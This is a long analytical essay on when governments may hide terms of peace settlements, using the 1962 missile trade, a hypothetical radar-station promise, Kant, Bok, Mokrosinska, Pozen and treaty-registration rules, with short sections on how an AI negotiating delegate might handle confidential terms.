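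The theory explains a good deal about 1962, when Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that a leaked letter could ruin his career. But the promise is believable only because exposure would hurt A's president, and that also gives B leverage over the president. Until the station closes, B has a reason to keep quiet, because publicity might stop the closure. Afterwards B has much less to lose, and could threaten to reveal the promise unless A gives it something more. A's legislature could not guard against this blackmail, because it would not know about the promise.

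A later formal model suggests that the two states may not need a secret for reassurance. *Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that keeping up a friendly front while secretly planning a hostile policy has drawbacks for a state. If so, friendly public behavior is some evidence of friendly intentions, and A and B could learn something about each other from what they do openly.

### When concealment pays

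A leader deciding whether to hide a term can compare the secret deal with having no deal at all. Let p be the chance of exposure, G the gain from the settlement after paying for the concessions, L the loss if the secret comes out, and M the harm to later decisions that people make on false beliefs. The leader should conceal only if

(1 − p)G − pL − M > 0

If G is 10, L is 15 and p is 0.2, the expected gain is 8 and the expected loss is 3. That leaves 5 before counting M, so a leader who ignores M goes ahead.

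M could easily be larger than 5. Suppose the legislature believes that B backed down for nothing, and this makes it 35 percentage points more likely to reject a later compromise worth 20 to A. Then M is 7, and the secret deal leaves A worse off by 2. Gelb blamed the myth of 1962 for this kind of harm.

| Chance of exposure | Net gain if the leader ignores M | Net gain if M is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7.5 | 0.5 |
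| 20 percent | 5 | −2 |
| 30 percent | 2.5 | −4.5 |
| 40 percent | 0 | −7 |

With these figures, a leader who ignores M will hide the term whenever the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. The constituency, if someone could ask it, would want the term hidden only below 12 percent. Between 12 and 40 percent, the leader keeps a secret that the constituency would not want kept.

Leaders have good reason to ignore M, because much of it falls on their successors while they take credit for a victory they won partly by giving something up. But their private estimate of L can make them too wary of secret deals. A president who would lose office over a leak may count that as a catastrophe and turn down a secret deal that would have been good for the country.

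The formula also compares the secret deal only with zero, which makes concealment look better than it is when an open deal is possible. Suppose public works projects costing 3 would persuade A's legislature to accept the full 5 in concessions. The open deal is then worth 7 to A, leaves nothing to expose, and creates no false beliefs. The secret deal, with a 20 percent chance of exposure, is worth 5 at best. The president should hide the term only if the secret deal is worth more than the best open one.

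The formula also leaves out timing. It assumes that exposure wipes out the whole gain, which fits a leak while B's troops are still leaving but not one ten years later. It also treats M as a fixed amount, although false beliefs do more damage the longer people hold them. If M grows by 1 a year, the secret's advantage in the example is gone after five years, and officials kept the Jupiter secret far longer than that.

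### The moral argument

All this shows when a leader can gain from hiding a term. Whether the leader may do so is a moral question, and the argument that the leader may runs roughly as follows:

- The constituency has authorised the leader to judge which deals serve it.
- Disclosing the term would destroy the good that the deal is meant to secure.
- The people who do not know about the term share in that good.
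- Therefore the leader may keep the term from them.

Elected leaders make many decisions that bind voters who would have decided differently. In *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that decisions about secrecy can be among them. Most defenders of state secrecy treat it as an exception to democratic government, excused when its benefits outweigh its harms. Mokrosinska derives it from the democratic state's right to rule. That right is "content-independent", which means that even a poor decision can bind people because of who made it and how. *State Secrecy and Democracy* (2023) likewise describes secrecy as a legitimate exercise of democratic authority rather than a justified suspension of it. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Mokrosinska goes further and argues that political decisions settle what the right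 to know covers, so people have no right to information that the decision-maker "authoritatively decides to withhold".

This argument is very useful to A's president because it does not depend on an emergency, but it does not justify the order the president gave. Mokrosinska denies that a government has a right to privacy against its citizens, because privacy would put its decisions beyond accountability. Citizens can legitimately demand oversight of what is secret, but their claim to oversee what is private is weaker. By shutting out the legislature's security committee, the president treats the radar promise as private rather than secret.

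The premise that disclosure would destroy the good has a long history. In 1796 the House of Representatives asked George Washington for the papers behind the Jay Treaty with Britain. He refused, writing in his *Message to the House of Representatives* that the success of foreign negotiations "must often depend on secrecy", and that disclosing every concession the negotiators had considered could damage later talks. But Washington was protecting instructions and abandoned proposals. The Senate had already approved the treaty, and newspapers had printed it. His argument supports keeping secret what A's delegate offered B and then withdrew, but not a promise that A has made.

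*Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2026) sets out Mokrosinska's doubts that necessity can authorise secrecy at all. Defenders such as Gabriel Schoenfeld, who justifies the secrecy of the project that built the first atomic bombs, hold that a democracy's survival outweighs accountability to its citizens. On the most plausible version of this view, accountability gives way only once a threat is serious enough. But the next threat will be unforeseen, and officials can argue that it calls for a lower threshold, and so on until the rule no longer restrains them. Mokrosinska's example is the British government's refusal to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war because it said the case was exceptional. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

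That leaves a narrower defence. Mokrosinska borrows a distinction from David Owen to say that events can vindicate an act nobody could have justified beforehand. The act was wrong, but the community has no reason to regret it. Many people probably feel this way about the missile trade. A president who hopes to be judged the same way needs the secret to come out eventually, because the public cannot judge a promise it has never heard of.

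So the premises about authority and necessity support each other less than they seem to. A president who has the authority to hide a term does not need to plead an emergency, and one with no other justification is, on Mokrosinska's account, acting without authority. A's president would do better to rely on authority.

The premise that the deal benefits those who do not know its terms holds only if the deal leaves A better off after counting M, and the president is not a neutral judge of that. Nearly everyone in A gains from avoiding a war, but the people whom the radar protected may gain less than others, and nobody has asked them. Putnam observes that leaders negotiate partly to become more popular, and sometimes to do things they want but cannot get through at home. A president who had wanted for years to close the station could use B's demand as an opportunity to do so.

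### Was the limit of 3 a decision?

The legislature would have approved concessions worth up to 3, and the president gave 5. An opponent will say that the legislature's limit was itself a decision, and that authority to judge deals does not include authority to overrule the legislature without telling it.

The president's best reply is that a win-set is a forecast. The legislature has not voted on the station, and the president only expects it to vote no. If the legislature had passed a law against closing the station, or if A's constitution required its consent, the president could not close it alone and the authority premise would fail. But if the president can close a radar station by ordinary executive order, the legislature's probable disapproval is a political obstacle, and the president is allowed to act despite it.

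But they normally do them in the open and take the consequences, so the defender has to explain why this president may escape them. One explanation is that 3 is the limit only in public. Legislators answer to voters, and some legislators who would denounce the closure on the floor might accept it in a closed room. Another is that the limit depends on what legislators know. Putnam notes that a win-set is smaller when constituents think they would lose little if the talks failed. If the president has intelligence that B will attack on Friday, a legislature with the same intelligence might approve 5.

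Both explanations are plausible, but they are reasons to tell some legislators in confidence rather than none at all. If there is really no time to consult anyone before Friday, the president can fairly act first, but lack of time doesn't justify keeping the deal from legislators after that.

The two branches may also sincerely disagree about whose decision it is. In his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* of April 1796, James Madison replied to Washington's refusal by describing a conflict in which two authorities "interpreted differently the extent of their respective powers". The House could have that argument because Washington had refused openly. A's legislature cannot argue about a promise it does not know about, so the president prevails without a dispute. The objection therefore succeeds against the order the president gave, but not against a more modest one, under which the president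 makes a promise within the president's own powers, keeps it from the public while the danger lasts and tells the committee as soon as there is time.

### What the view asks of an AI delegate

On this view, an AI delegate should keep the president's confidence as a trusted human envoy would. It should not tell legislators or reporters about the station just because it thinks they ought to know. If the constituency authorised the president to decide who should know, it did not also authorise the delegate to revisit that decision. The law of agency also imposes a duty of confidence, though it is harder to say to whom a state's delegate owes it.

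In practice, a president who expects the delegate to inform the legislature will send somebody else, possibly a loyal friend with fewer scruples, and the public will know no more than before. A delegate that accidentally reveals the terms is no better. In the example with G at 10 and L at 15, if an unreliable delegate raises the chance of exposure from 20 to 45 percent, the value of the secret deal before counting M falls from 5 to −1.25. The leakiest model Liu tested would probably do worse.

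A good envoy is also frank with the principal in private. The delegate took part in the whole negotiation, so it may know better than the president how many people in B have heard the promise and what they could gain by revealing it. It should tell the president this, and should also raise M, which the president is likely to overlook, and any open deal that might do nearly as well. If the president still wants silence, the delegate should comply. A human envoy who found this intolerable could resign, and the nearest equivalent for an AI system is to decline the assignment before the talks begin, when the president can still find a replacement.

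The duty covers only what the president chose to keep secret, not promises the delegate made on its own initiative. It also does not cover making a concession that the law reserves for the legislature, because the president has no such authority to delegate. The delegate should therefore ask whether the president has the authority to give away the station before B signs, while the president can still offer something else.

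## The case for telling the public every term

If the president told only a committee about the radar station, A's voters would still think that B had withdrawn without getting anything in return. Some critics of secret diplomacy object to that too. They accept that negotiators may talk in private, but they want a government that announces a deal to publish every promise it made.

### Kant's publicity test

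The German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty. Its first article declares a peace settlement invalid if it secretly reserves issues for a future war. An appendix adds that all actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). A maxim is the principle someone acts on. Kant reasoned that if announcing the principle behind a ruler's plan would defeat the plan by making everyone resist it, the reason must be that the principle threatens them all with injustice.

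One of Kant's examples resembles the radar case. A ruler promises another state aid or territory, then wants to break the promise. The ruler claims to have made it as a sovereign who answers to nobody, and says it doesn't bind an official who must answer to the state. Kant replies that a ruler who announced this principle would find no allies. A's president also plays two roles, acting towards B as someone with full authority to give up the station and towards the legislature as someone who gave up nothing. Suppose the president announced a policy of telling legislators about the concessions they would accept and hiding the others. Legislators would stop believing any account of a deal, so the president could no longer hide concessions this way.

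Passing the test does not make a principle just. Kant noted that a ruler with decidedly superior power does not need to hide any plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of the despot's principles will pass. A president with a docile legislature could announce the radar principle and lose nothing. The test therefore works best on leaders who have reason to fear their constituency.

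### How to word the principle

The philosopher David Luban, in a 1996 analysis discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the result of Kant's test depends on how generally the maxim is worded. Police cannot announce that they will raid a gang's warehouse on Tuesday, because the gang would leave on Monday, but they can announce that they raid criminals without warning. The raid is just under either wording, so a very specific maxim can fail the test for reasons unrelated to justice. A very general maxim can allow almost anything, and Kant did not say how general the maxim should be.

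Luban suggests fixing this by asking why publicity would defeat the policy. Self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if the people who would get in the way have grounds that are at least partly morally justifiable, and the gang has none. The table applies this idea to four principles A's president might act on.

| Principle | Would announcing it defeat it? | Do those who would resist have good grounds? |
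|---|---|---|
| Close this station by June and tell nobody why | Yes | Depends on why they object |
| Hide any concession the legislature would reject | Yes | Yes, since legislators would be defending their right to decide |
| Hide a retreat from voters who punish every retreat | Probably | Not if they object only out of pride |
| Hide a term for a fixed time, under rules the legislature has passed | No | Few would resist |

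The president's order fails Kant's test if its purpose is to get around the legislature. It comes closer to passing if the president only wants to avoid objections that come from voters' pride, though the president would have to be right about what voters object to. A principle of limited secrecy approved in advance passes, so the test does not by itself require a government to publish every term.

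Luban gets closer to that conclusion with a practical argument. He writes that the best way to make officials adopt policies that could survive publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will become public. He also answers the claim that leaders should keep secrets because the public is ignorant. That argument works only if the leaders are less ignorant than the public, which depends on how a country selects them.

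The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their effect on general happiness, and he thought that some actions could be right only if done secretly. He added that this opinion should also stay fairly secret. Lying, for example, might be acceptable while it was rare, but people would become less reluctant to lie if everyone recognised it as legitimate. A's president could likewise argue that hiding one term does little harm if nobody learns that presidents hide terms. But every president can reason like this, and the public cannot find out how rare the exceptions are.

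### Who has to justify a secret

In *Secrets* (1982), the ethicist Sissela Bok argues that people who hold power over others must justify keeping secrets, because secrecy increases their power and tends to spread and invite abuse. She leaves private individuals a good deal of room for secrecy. According to Kirkus Reviews, she does not treat secrecy as wrong unless there is a good reason for it, as she had treated lying in an earlier book, because secrecy protects some people's liberty while impairing other people's.

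Who bears this burden often decides the outcome. A's legislators would need to see a secret before they could show that it was harmful. If the president has to show that secrecy is necessary, the term becomes public unless the president can make a case. Officials also easily exaggerate the need for secrecy and so classify too much, as Mokrosinska notes on the Blog of the APA. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in a 1999 lecture that secrecy both comes from mistrust between a government and its people and worsens it.

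Bok accepts that some military and state secrecy is inevitable, according to *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a review of her book, but she wants officials to explain the reasons for it publicly even where they keep the secret. Bernard Williams, in the London Review of Books, agrees with her that there is no reason to hide the general considerations that govern official secrecy. A president could meet this demand with a shallow secret, by telling the legislature that the agreement has a confidential annex and explaining why, but not with a deep one.

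She is also wary of appeals to the public's "right to know". She argues that someone has a right to know something only if somebody else has a duty to disclose it, and that reporters often invoke the right where nobody has that duty. The legislature's claim does not have this weakness, since the president has to account to it for what A has promised.

### A vote on half a deal

The argument from consent is simpler than Kant's and probably stronger. Suppose a union's general secretary negotiates a pay rise and also signs a side letter that lets the employer close a depot. The secretary shows the members only the pay rise, and they accept it by 600 votes to 400. If the letter would have changed 250 of the yes votes to no, the members would have rejected the full deal by 650 to 350. They voted without knowing about the depot, so their vote was not consent to what the union had agreed to.

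A constituency also cannot punish anyone for a term it does not know about. In A, people who relied on the radar for early warning might re-elect the president for making B back down. A few might guess what had happened, but a guess is of limited use. Luban distinguishes between people knowing something and each of them also knowing that the others know it. Voters usually need the second kind of knowledge to act together. In 1963 a few Republicans and Air Force officers suspected a missile trade, but their separate suspicions came to nothing.

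The hidden term can still bind the constituency. In international law, a secret written treaty has the same legal force as a published one. A state can disown a treaty that its leader had no constitutional power to sign, but only if the breach was manifest. In a 2002 case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the International Court of Justice held that limits on a head of state's power to sign treaties are not manifest "unless at least properly publicized". It added that states have no general duty to keep up with one another's constitutional law. So if A's next government kept the radar station open, B could lawfully suspend some of its own obligations to A as a countermeasure, and A's voters would suffer because their government broke a promise they had never heard of.

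The president can appeal to the general authority that comes with being elected. But voters can normally take that authority back if they dislike how the leader uses it, and they can use that power sensibly only if they can see what the leader has done.

### From Sykes-Picot to the League

In 1916 Britain and France, with Russia's agreement, secretly divided much of the Ottoman Empire's Arab territory into areas they would control or influence. Mark Sykes and François Georges-Picot negotiated the deal, now called the Sykes-Picot agreement. Britain had meanwhile encouraged Hussein, the Sharif of Mecca, to expect an independent Arab state if he revolted against the Ottomans. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks, who had just taken power in Russia, found the agreement in the tsar's archives and published it. The *Manchester Guardian* printed it in Britain a few days later. British and French voters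 learned that their governments had been fighting partly for territory, and Arab leaders learned that Britain had made promises that were hard to reconcile.

People had objected to secret treaties before then. The French constitution of 1875 let the president withhold a treaty from parliament for as long as the interest and safety of the state required. Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, records that a prewar attempt to revise this provision failed in the Chamber of Deputies by 372 votes to 146. The war changed the politics of the question. Deeks, in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, writes that states had used secret treaties to conceal expansionist ambitions, which had prolonged the war and left them deeply distrustful of one another.

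On 8 January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson set out American war aims in his Fourteen Points. The first was "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", with no private international understandings afterwards. The following year the founders of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, turned part of this into law. Article 18 of the League's Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League's Secretariat, which would publish it. Under the same article, "no such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered." According to Donaldson, Wilson contributed that sanction himself.

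Governments soon looked for ways around Article 18 of the League Covenant. In September 1920 France and Belgium concluded a military accord but registered only an exchange of letters approving it. The League's secretary-general, Eric Drummond, decided that the Secretariat would have to rely on "the pledged word of France and Belgium" that the accord did not conflict with the Covenant. The British Treasury worried that the article would cover financial arrangements that were "not even published to our own Parliament", and that secrecy was itself a fairly good reason for having the article.

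In 1921 the League asked five lawyers, including the legal advisers to the British, French and Belgian foreign ministries, to study the rule. They proposed that the only consequence of not registering a treaty should be that states could not invoke it before the League's organs. The *Manchester Guardian* called this "A Threat to the League", and members did not amend the article.

The Franco-Belgian letters were still causing trouble nine years later, when a member of the House of Commons asked whether a registered treaty had to be published in full to be valid. According to Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates, the government answered that a secret engagement attached to a registered treaty between two states could not be held binding if either state disputed it. Under that reading, B could not have relied on the radar promise, and A's next government could have repudiated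 it. But one of them had to dispute the promise first, and neither would while both wanted to keep it secret.

### The UN's weaker rule

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter kept the duty to register treaties but weakened the penalty for failing to do so. Members must register every treaty and international agreement "as soon as possible" with the UN Secretariat, which must publish it. A party to an unregistered agreement may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. But the agreement is still binding, and the parties can take disputes about it to tribunals outside the UN. This is close to what the five lawyers proposed in 1921.

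The Secretariat has little power to enforce the duty. A United Nations review of practice from 1989 to 1994 describes a member state that submitted several agreements without their annexes. When the Secretariat asked for them, the state withdrew its request for registration because the annexes were confidential. The Secretariat reminded the state of its duty and said it assumed the withdrawal was temporary.

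In the radar case, the sanction would fall on B, which could not take A to the International Court of Justice if the station stayed open. That makes a secret promise slightly less valuable to B but doesn't help A's legislature. Two governments that have agreed to hide a promise are also unlikely to want to argue about it in open court.

The president and B's leader can avoid Article 102 by keeping the promise informal. They could sign a memorandum saying that A "intends" to close the station and that the text creates no legal obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on such agreements. Its drafting committee has provisionally defined them as written agreements that do not in themselves create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law (Fife 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). They are common, but Bradley,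 Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, found that the American executive branch did not centrally collect its nonbinding agreements or systematically report them to Congress. Recent legislation has partly closed this gap.

An informal promise can last a long time. In the early twentieth century, the United States wanted to put an immigration agreement with Japan into a Senate-approved treaty. A treaty would have exposed Japan's government to criticism at home, so the two governments left the agreement scattered through a long diplomatic correspondence. Donaldson notes that the agreement outlasted its writers' time in office. Robert Kennedy's spoken assurance in 1962 was even less formal, since it left no text to register.

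Deeks's evidence partly undercuts the case against secret agreements. Most secret agreements revealed since 1945 comply with the UN Charter's rules on force and human rights. The United States has used some of them, for instance, to require states that buy its weapons to follow the laws of war. The exceptions include the Protocol of Sèvres, which prepared Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. The known agreements are mostly American and may not be typical, but they suggest that governments often keep terms secret for reasons other than planning aggression. They do not show that voters would have approved of the terms. Deeks also suggests that governments may keep secret agreements lawful partly because they fear leaks, which supports Luban's point that officials behave better when they expect exposure.

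### Open terms after private talks

Wilson had called for open diplomacy, but at the Paris peace conference of 1919 he settled many of the main terms in private meetings with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy, and critics accused him of hypocrisy. He had qualified the first of his Fourteen Points the year before, in a letter to Robert Lansing, his secretary of state, explaining that he meant to rule out only secret agreements, not private discussion of delicate matters. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "openly arrived at", but it is a better policy.

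Negotiators who work in private find it easier to change their minds. James Madison said that members of the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution would have felt bound to defend their first positions if they had taken them publicly. The political theorist Jon Elster, as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends combining closed committees with open plenary debate when writing a constitution, because privacy allows serious discussion and publicity ensures that any deals "are capable of withstanding the light of day".

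Elster also thinks that an audience makes speakers hide their selfish motives and may eventually make them less selfish. The evidence for this is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union already appealed to the common good in private, and that publicity could make them sound more self-interested. Other critics warn that speakers in public make shallow arguments and grandstand.

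These objections apply mainly to open talks, but publishing only the terms does not fully avoid them. A president who knows that the radar promise will appear in the newspapers may turn it down and make a worse concession that looks better. The president can reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for the trade with the terms, though some voters will read only the terms.

### Terms that would not survive publication

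A police raid is often used as the example of a policy that works only while it is secret. But that secrecy ends on the day of the raid, when everyone can see what the police have done and complain about it. The secrecy the president ordered has no such end, because people will see the station close but will not learn that it was part of the deal.

A government can also publish a commitment while withholding details that would help an enemy. A could announce that it will close a particular radar station by June without disclosing the station's frequencies or its route for moving the equipment. But governments abuse this distinction. Deeks describes how Britain and France put part of an agreement into a public document and the rest into secret "technical" papers. A workable rule would treat as a term anything that A must do, give up or allow, whatever the negotiators call the document that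 contains it.

Publishing every term is hard to defend when publishing the commitment itself would wreck the deal and start a war. A defender can answer that leaders exaggerate this danger, and that Kennedy's plan for a public trade through U Thant suggests openness might have worked in 1962. But nobody can be sure it would have, and a rule with no exceptions would sometimes sacrifice people's lives to protect their right to be consulted, when many of them would presumably have preferred to be told a year later. Neither Kant's test nor Bok's argument requires such a strict rule, since both allow secrecy under public rules. The consent argument comes closest to requiring it, unless people can consent in advance to learning some terms late.

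### What the view asks of an AI delegate

On the strict version of this view, an AI delegate should refuse to conclude any term that will not be published with the deal. It should tell the president so before the talks begin, and tell B when they open. It can still keep A's instructions, limits and abandoned offers to itself. If B asks A to close the radar station, the delegate can bargain over the closure as long as it appears in the text both governments will publish. If the president orders it to move the closure into a private letter, the delegate should refuse both to conclude the deal and to draft an announcement that omits the closure. It does not have to report the president to the legislature, because a duty to refuse secret promises does not include a duty to expose them.

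The delegate also needs some protection against a president who agrees to publish everything and later publishes only part. It could insist on a clause stating that the deal takes effect only on publication and that no promise outside the published text has any force. Commercial contracts often contain a similar clause about side promises. The clause would recreate the sanction of Article 18 between A and B, and it would give B its own reason to make sure the radar term was published. It would not stop the president from sending a relative to give B a spoken assurance.

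A known rule of this kind would also restore A's bargaining advantage from having a small win-set, because the delegate could truthfully say it had no power to add a secret concession. If B needed more than A's legislature would approve, the president would have to persuade the legislature, send a different negotiator or go without a deal. The delegate's rule would pass Kant's test because it works better when everyone knows about it.

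## The case for secrecy under limits the public has accepted

A constituency could agree in advance to learn some terms late. Suppose A's legislature debates and passes a law that lets a president keep part of a peace settlement confidential for a year, provided the security committee reads it first. If the president used this law to hide the radar promise, voters would not know about the station, but they would know that settlements can contain hidden terms, who checks them and when they are disclosed. On this middle view, a particular secret can be legitimate if the rule that permits it is public and was open to debate.

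### Debating the practice

This view draws heavily on the work of the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who discussed secrecy in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Thompson returned to the subject in the paper *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He pointed out that a public can't give fully informed consent to a secret, because telling people enough to get their consent would reveal it. He called this a "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", after the limit in physics on what an observer can measure at the same time.

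People can, however, debate whether a kind of secret should be kept without debating any particular secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a study of government secrets in American law, gives the example of undercover agents. Americans expect their government to use such agents against foreign terrorists and to classify documents that identify the agents. They can argue about whether it should do so, and vote accordingly, without anyone naming an agent. The agent's name is a first-order secret, and openness about the practice is "second-order publicity".

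Gutmann and Thompson also distinguish "particular secrets", such as sources and targets, from "general secrets", which concern a government's wider plans and goals. General secrets are harder to defend. In the radar promise, which station A will close looks like a particular secret, but that A made a concession to get B's withdrawal is a general one, because it affects how voters judge the whole policy and what they expect from the next crisis. Under this distinction, the president might hide which station will close but would have to admit that A had given something up.

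Thompson concedes that some policies fail if people know even that the practice exists. Pozen's example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, where any hint of a covert scheme would put people on guard. Most settlements are different, since the counterpart already knows the confidential term. But a notice attached to one settlement can reveal the term it is meant to protect. Khrushchev had publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles, so if Kennedy had announced that the October 1962 agreement had a confidential part, most people would have guessed what it was. A government could instead rely on a general notice, such as a law saying that any settlement may have a confidential part, and refuse to say whether a given one does. The law itself can be completely open. Woods (2018), in *The Transparency Tax*, finds that people can demand maximal transparency about the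 law's obligations, even though other kinds of openness involve trade-offs.

### Measuring the depth of a secret

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in 1988 to analyse private dealings such as contracts. Gutmann and Thompson later applied it to governments. Pozen argues that a secret's depth is a matter of degree, and measures it by how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

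Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. Officers of one intelligence agency tend to have similar aims and habits, but a few Justice Department lawyers who hear of the assassination plot may try to stop it, because their main job is to enforce the law. Timing also matters, because a public that learns of the assassination the next day can no longer influence the plan.

The table applies these measures to three instructions that A's president might give. It assumes that ten people in the president's office know about the radar promise and that the security committee has 15 members from several parties.

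| | Tell nobody else | Tell the committee only | Tell the committee and announce a confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many know that a term is hidden | 10 | 25 | Anyone who follows the news |
| What sorts of people | The president's aides | Aides and legislators, including opponents | Also reporters, voters and interest groups |
| How much outsiders know | Nothing | The committee knows everything, the public nothing | The committee knows everything, the public that an annex exists |
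| When they learn it | Perhaps never | Before signing | The committee before signing, the public at signing |
| Depth | Very deep | Intermediate | Shallow |

Telling the committee before signing would add only 15 people to those who know the terms, but the president did not appoint them and some of them hope to win the next election. They may also know something useful. For example, a member whose district includes the station might point out that civilian airports rely on it, which the president's aides had overlooked. Telling the committee a week after signing would be worse, but it could still help because the station would still be open and the committee could object, although A might then have to break its word.

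A's president could claim that even the first instruction creates only a shallow secret, because everyone knows that settlements involve concessions. But almost any secret looks shallow under a general enough description. Pozen raises this problem about the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War, which Gutmann and Thompson class as a deep secret. Congress had declared war publicly, and everybody expected secret military work. But hardly anyone expected experiments of this kind, so the declaration did not give effective notice of them. A's voters might likewise expect their government to pull back some troops but have no reason to think it would close a station it had always called vital.

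Deep secrecy can also be bad for the people keeping the secret. An official who objects to a secret that very few colleagues know about may have nobody to tell except a reporter. Pozen thinks this explains why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme. But a secret is usually more likely to leak when more people know it, so this is only a partial answer to a president who distrusts the committee.

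### Closed talks and public reasons

Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge reach a similar position from the study of legislatures, in a chapter of *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, edited by Mansbridge and Martin (2013). They argue that in a democracy the people must be able to act as well as resist abuses of power. A legislature that cannot agree on anything leaves problems unsolved and shifts power to presidents, agencies and courts. Negotiating in private makes agreement easier, so supporters of democracy have a reason to accept it despite its dangers.

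Warren and Mansbridge propose that a just negotiation would represent the interests of everyone it affects and give the parties equal power. They treat these as ideals, since negotiations rarely meet them. They also distinguish transparency in process, which lets the public see what negotiators did, from transparency in rationale, which gives the public the reasons for the result. If the stated reasons are the real ones, citizens can often judge a deal without seeing a record of the talks. But they acknowledge that citizens may be unable to tell whether the reasons are genuine without that record.

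Rusk's testimony in 1963 shows how serious this difficulty is. The reasons he gave for removing the Jupiter missiles were true, but they did not explain why the United States was removing them then. To be acceptable, closed talks therefore need, among other things, an overseer who can compare the public reasons with the record.

Warren and Mansbridge defend closed meetings whose results everyone can see. Their argument does not extend easily to a hidden result, because the president cannot give the public the real reasons for B's withdrawal without mentioning the concession. Their argument could cover the radar promise only if the committee represented the people affected and the president later published the term and the reasons for it. Even then, the delay would need its own justification.

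### Five conditions

These arguments suggest conditions under which a president could properly hide a term:

- **A public rule.** A rule adopted after open debate allows secrets of this kind.
- **A real need.** Publishing the term now would cause serious harm, and no open deal would do about as well.
- **No lie.** Nobody protects the secret by stating something false.
- **An informed overseer.** Someone the president did not choose sees the whole deal in time to object.
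- **An end date.** The term and the reasons for hiding it become public by a fixed date.

The radar order fails the first condition unless A already has a suitable law. A president who asks for one during the standoff will make everyone suspect a concession, so the legislature needs to pass it in quieter times. The law should specify which kinds of terms a president may hide, because permission to hide "anything in the national interest" would give voters almost no notice. Kennedy's promise also fails this condition, since the participants' accounts do not suggest that anyone in his office looked for a public rule that allowed it.

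The radar promise could meet the second condition while B's troops are still in place. Once they have gone home, the president needs a new reason for secrecy, such as evidence that B would send them back if the promise became public. The missile trade probably met this condition in October 1962, although Kennedy's fallback plan raises doubt about that. It probably no longer met the condition once the missiles had gone.

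A public that accepts a rule of silence has not accepted false statements, so the rule does not permit lying. If A's law warns that announcements may be incomplete, listeners know not to treat an announcement as the whole deal. A denial that any other term exists cancels that warning. Pozen also notes that cover stories tend to make a secret deeper, and the president's order may eventually require one. Kennedy's call to Eisenhower and Rusk's answer to Hickenlooper both violate the condition against lying.

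The order fails the fourth condition by excluding the security committee. Kennedy likewise told none of the legislators who could have questioned the promise, and his brother returned the letter that would have recorded it. A's president could meet the condition by letting the committee read the agreement before B signs. If B may attack within hours, the law could allow the president to act first and report within, say, two days.

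The president's order also has no end date. Kennedy's promise had none either, and Sorensen's public confession came more than 26 years later. A year of secrecy might be long enough in A's case for B's troops to leave and the station to close. The end date should fall before the next election where possible, because voters who learn about the station afterwards have lost their best chance to punish or reward the president. An overseer might have to approve any delay, since a president could otherwise keep postponing publication.

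The missile trade did not clearly meet any of the five conditions throughout, though it plausibly met one, real need, for a few months. Pozen offers a looser set of considerations for cases in which officials cannot safely reveal even that a policy exists. Such secrecy is less objectionable if the officials have clear authority, face a crisis, pursue narrow and uncontroversial aims, would risk severe harm by disclosing the policy, and admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. The missile trade does better on this list, but officials still failed to admit it promptly.

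Announcing a confidential annex would not be enough by itself. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points out that shallow secrets can also hide illegal conduct. People may know that an annex exists but have no way to discover that it breaks the law.

### Can an overseer who shares the secret be trusted?

Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), doubts that oversight can solve the problem. He considers a court or expert panel that would decide when a president must share secrets with Congress. It would have to know whether the president was concealing wrongdoing or keeping a delicate diplomatic move from "a loudmouth on the relevant congressional committee", and outsiders are unlikely to have the political knowledge to tell. The decision also depends on values, because someone who cares most about public participation will weigh a possible leak differently from someone who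 cares most about security. The panel would also have to hear evidence in secret, so citizens could not tell whether the government or a political faction had captured it.

Giving the job to a few legislators does not remove this last problem. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar argues that they would become objects of suspicion because the public could not see how they behaved as overseers. The public could not tell whether A's committee had approved the radar secret because the deal is good, because its chair wants a favour from the president, or because its members do not want to be blamed for a war. Sagar points to the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 what it had approved, many people questioned the court's legitimacy as well as the surveillance.

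Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, thinks Sagar gives up on oversight too quickly. Officials and legislators do sometimes release what other officials want to hide. Between 1996 and 2012, an American appeals panel of executive officials completely overturned 27 percent of the classification decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41 percent. In 1992 Congress passed a law that led to the release of millions of pages about President Kennedy's assassination, often over the objections of the agencies that had classified them.

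These examples are encouraging, but they mostly concern records that somebody knew to ask for. They are weaker evidence about a spoken promise that no outsider has heard of, so the overseer has to receive the radar term automatically. An end date also answers part of Sagar's argument. If the committee's decision becomes public along with the term, voters can eventually judge the committee, and its members will know this when they decide. Until then, Sagar is right that voters would have to trust people whose work they cannot see.

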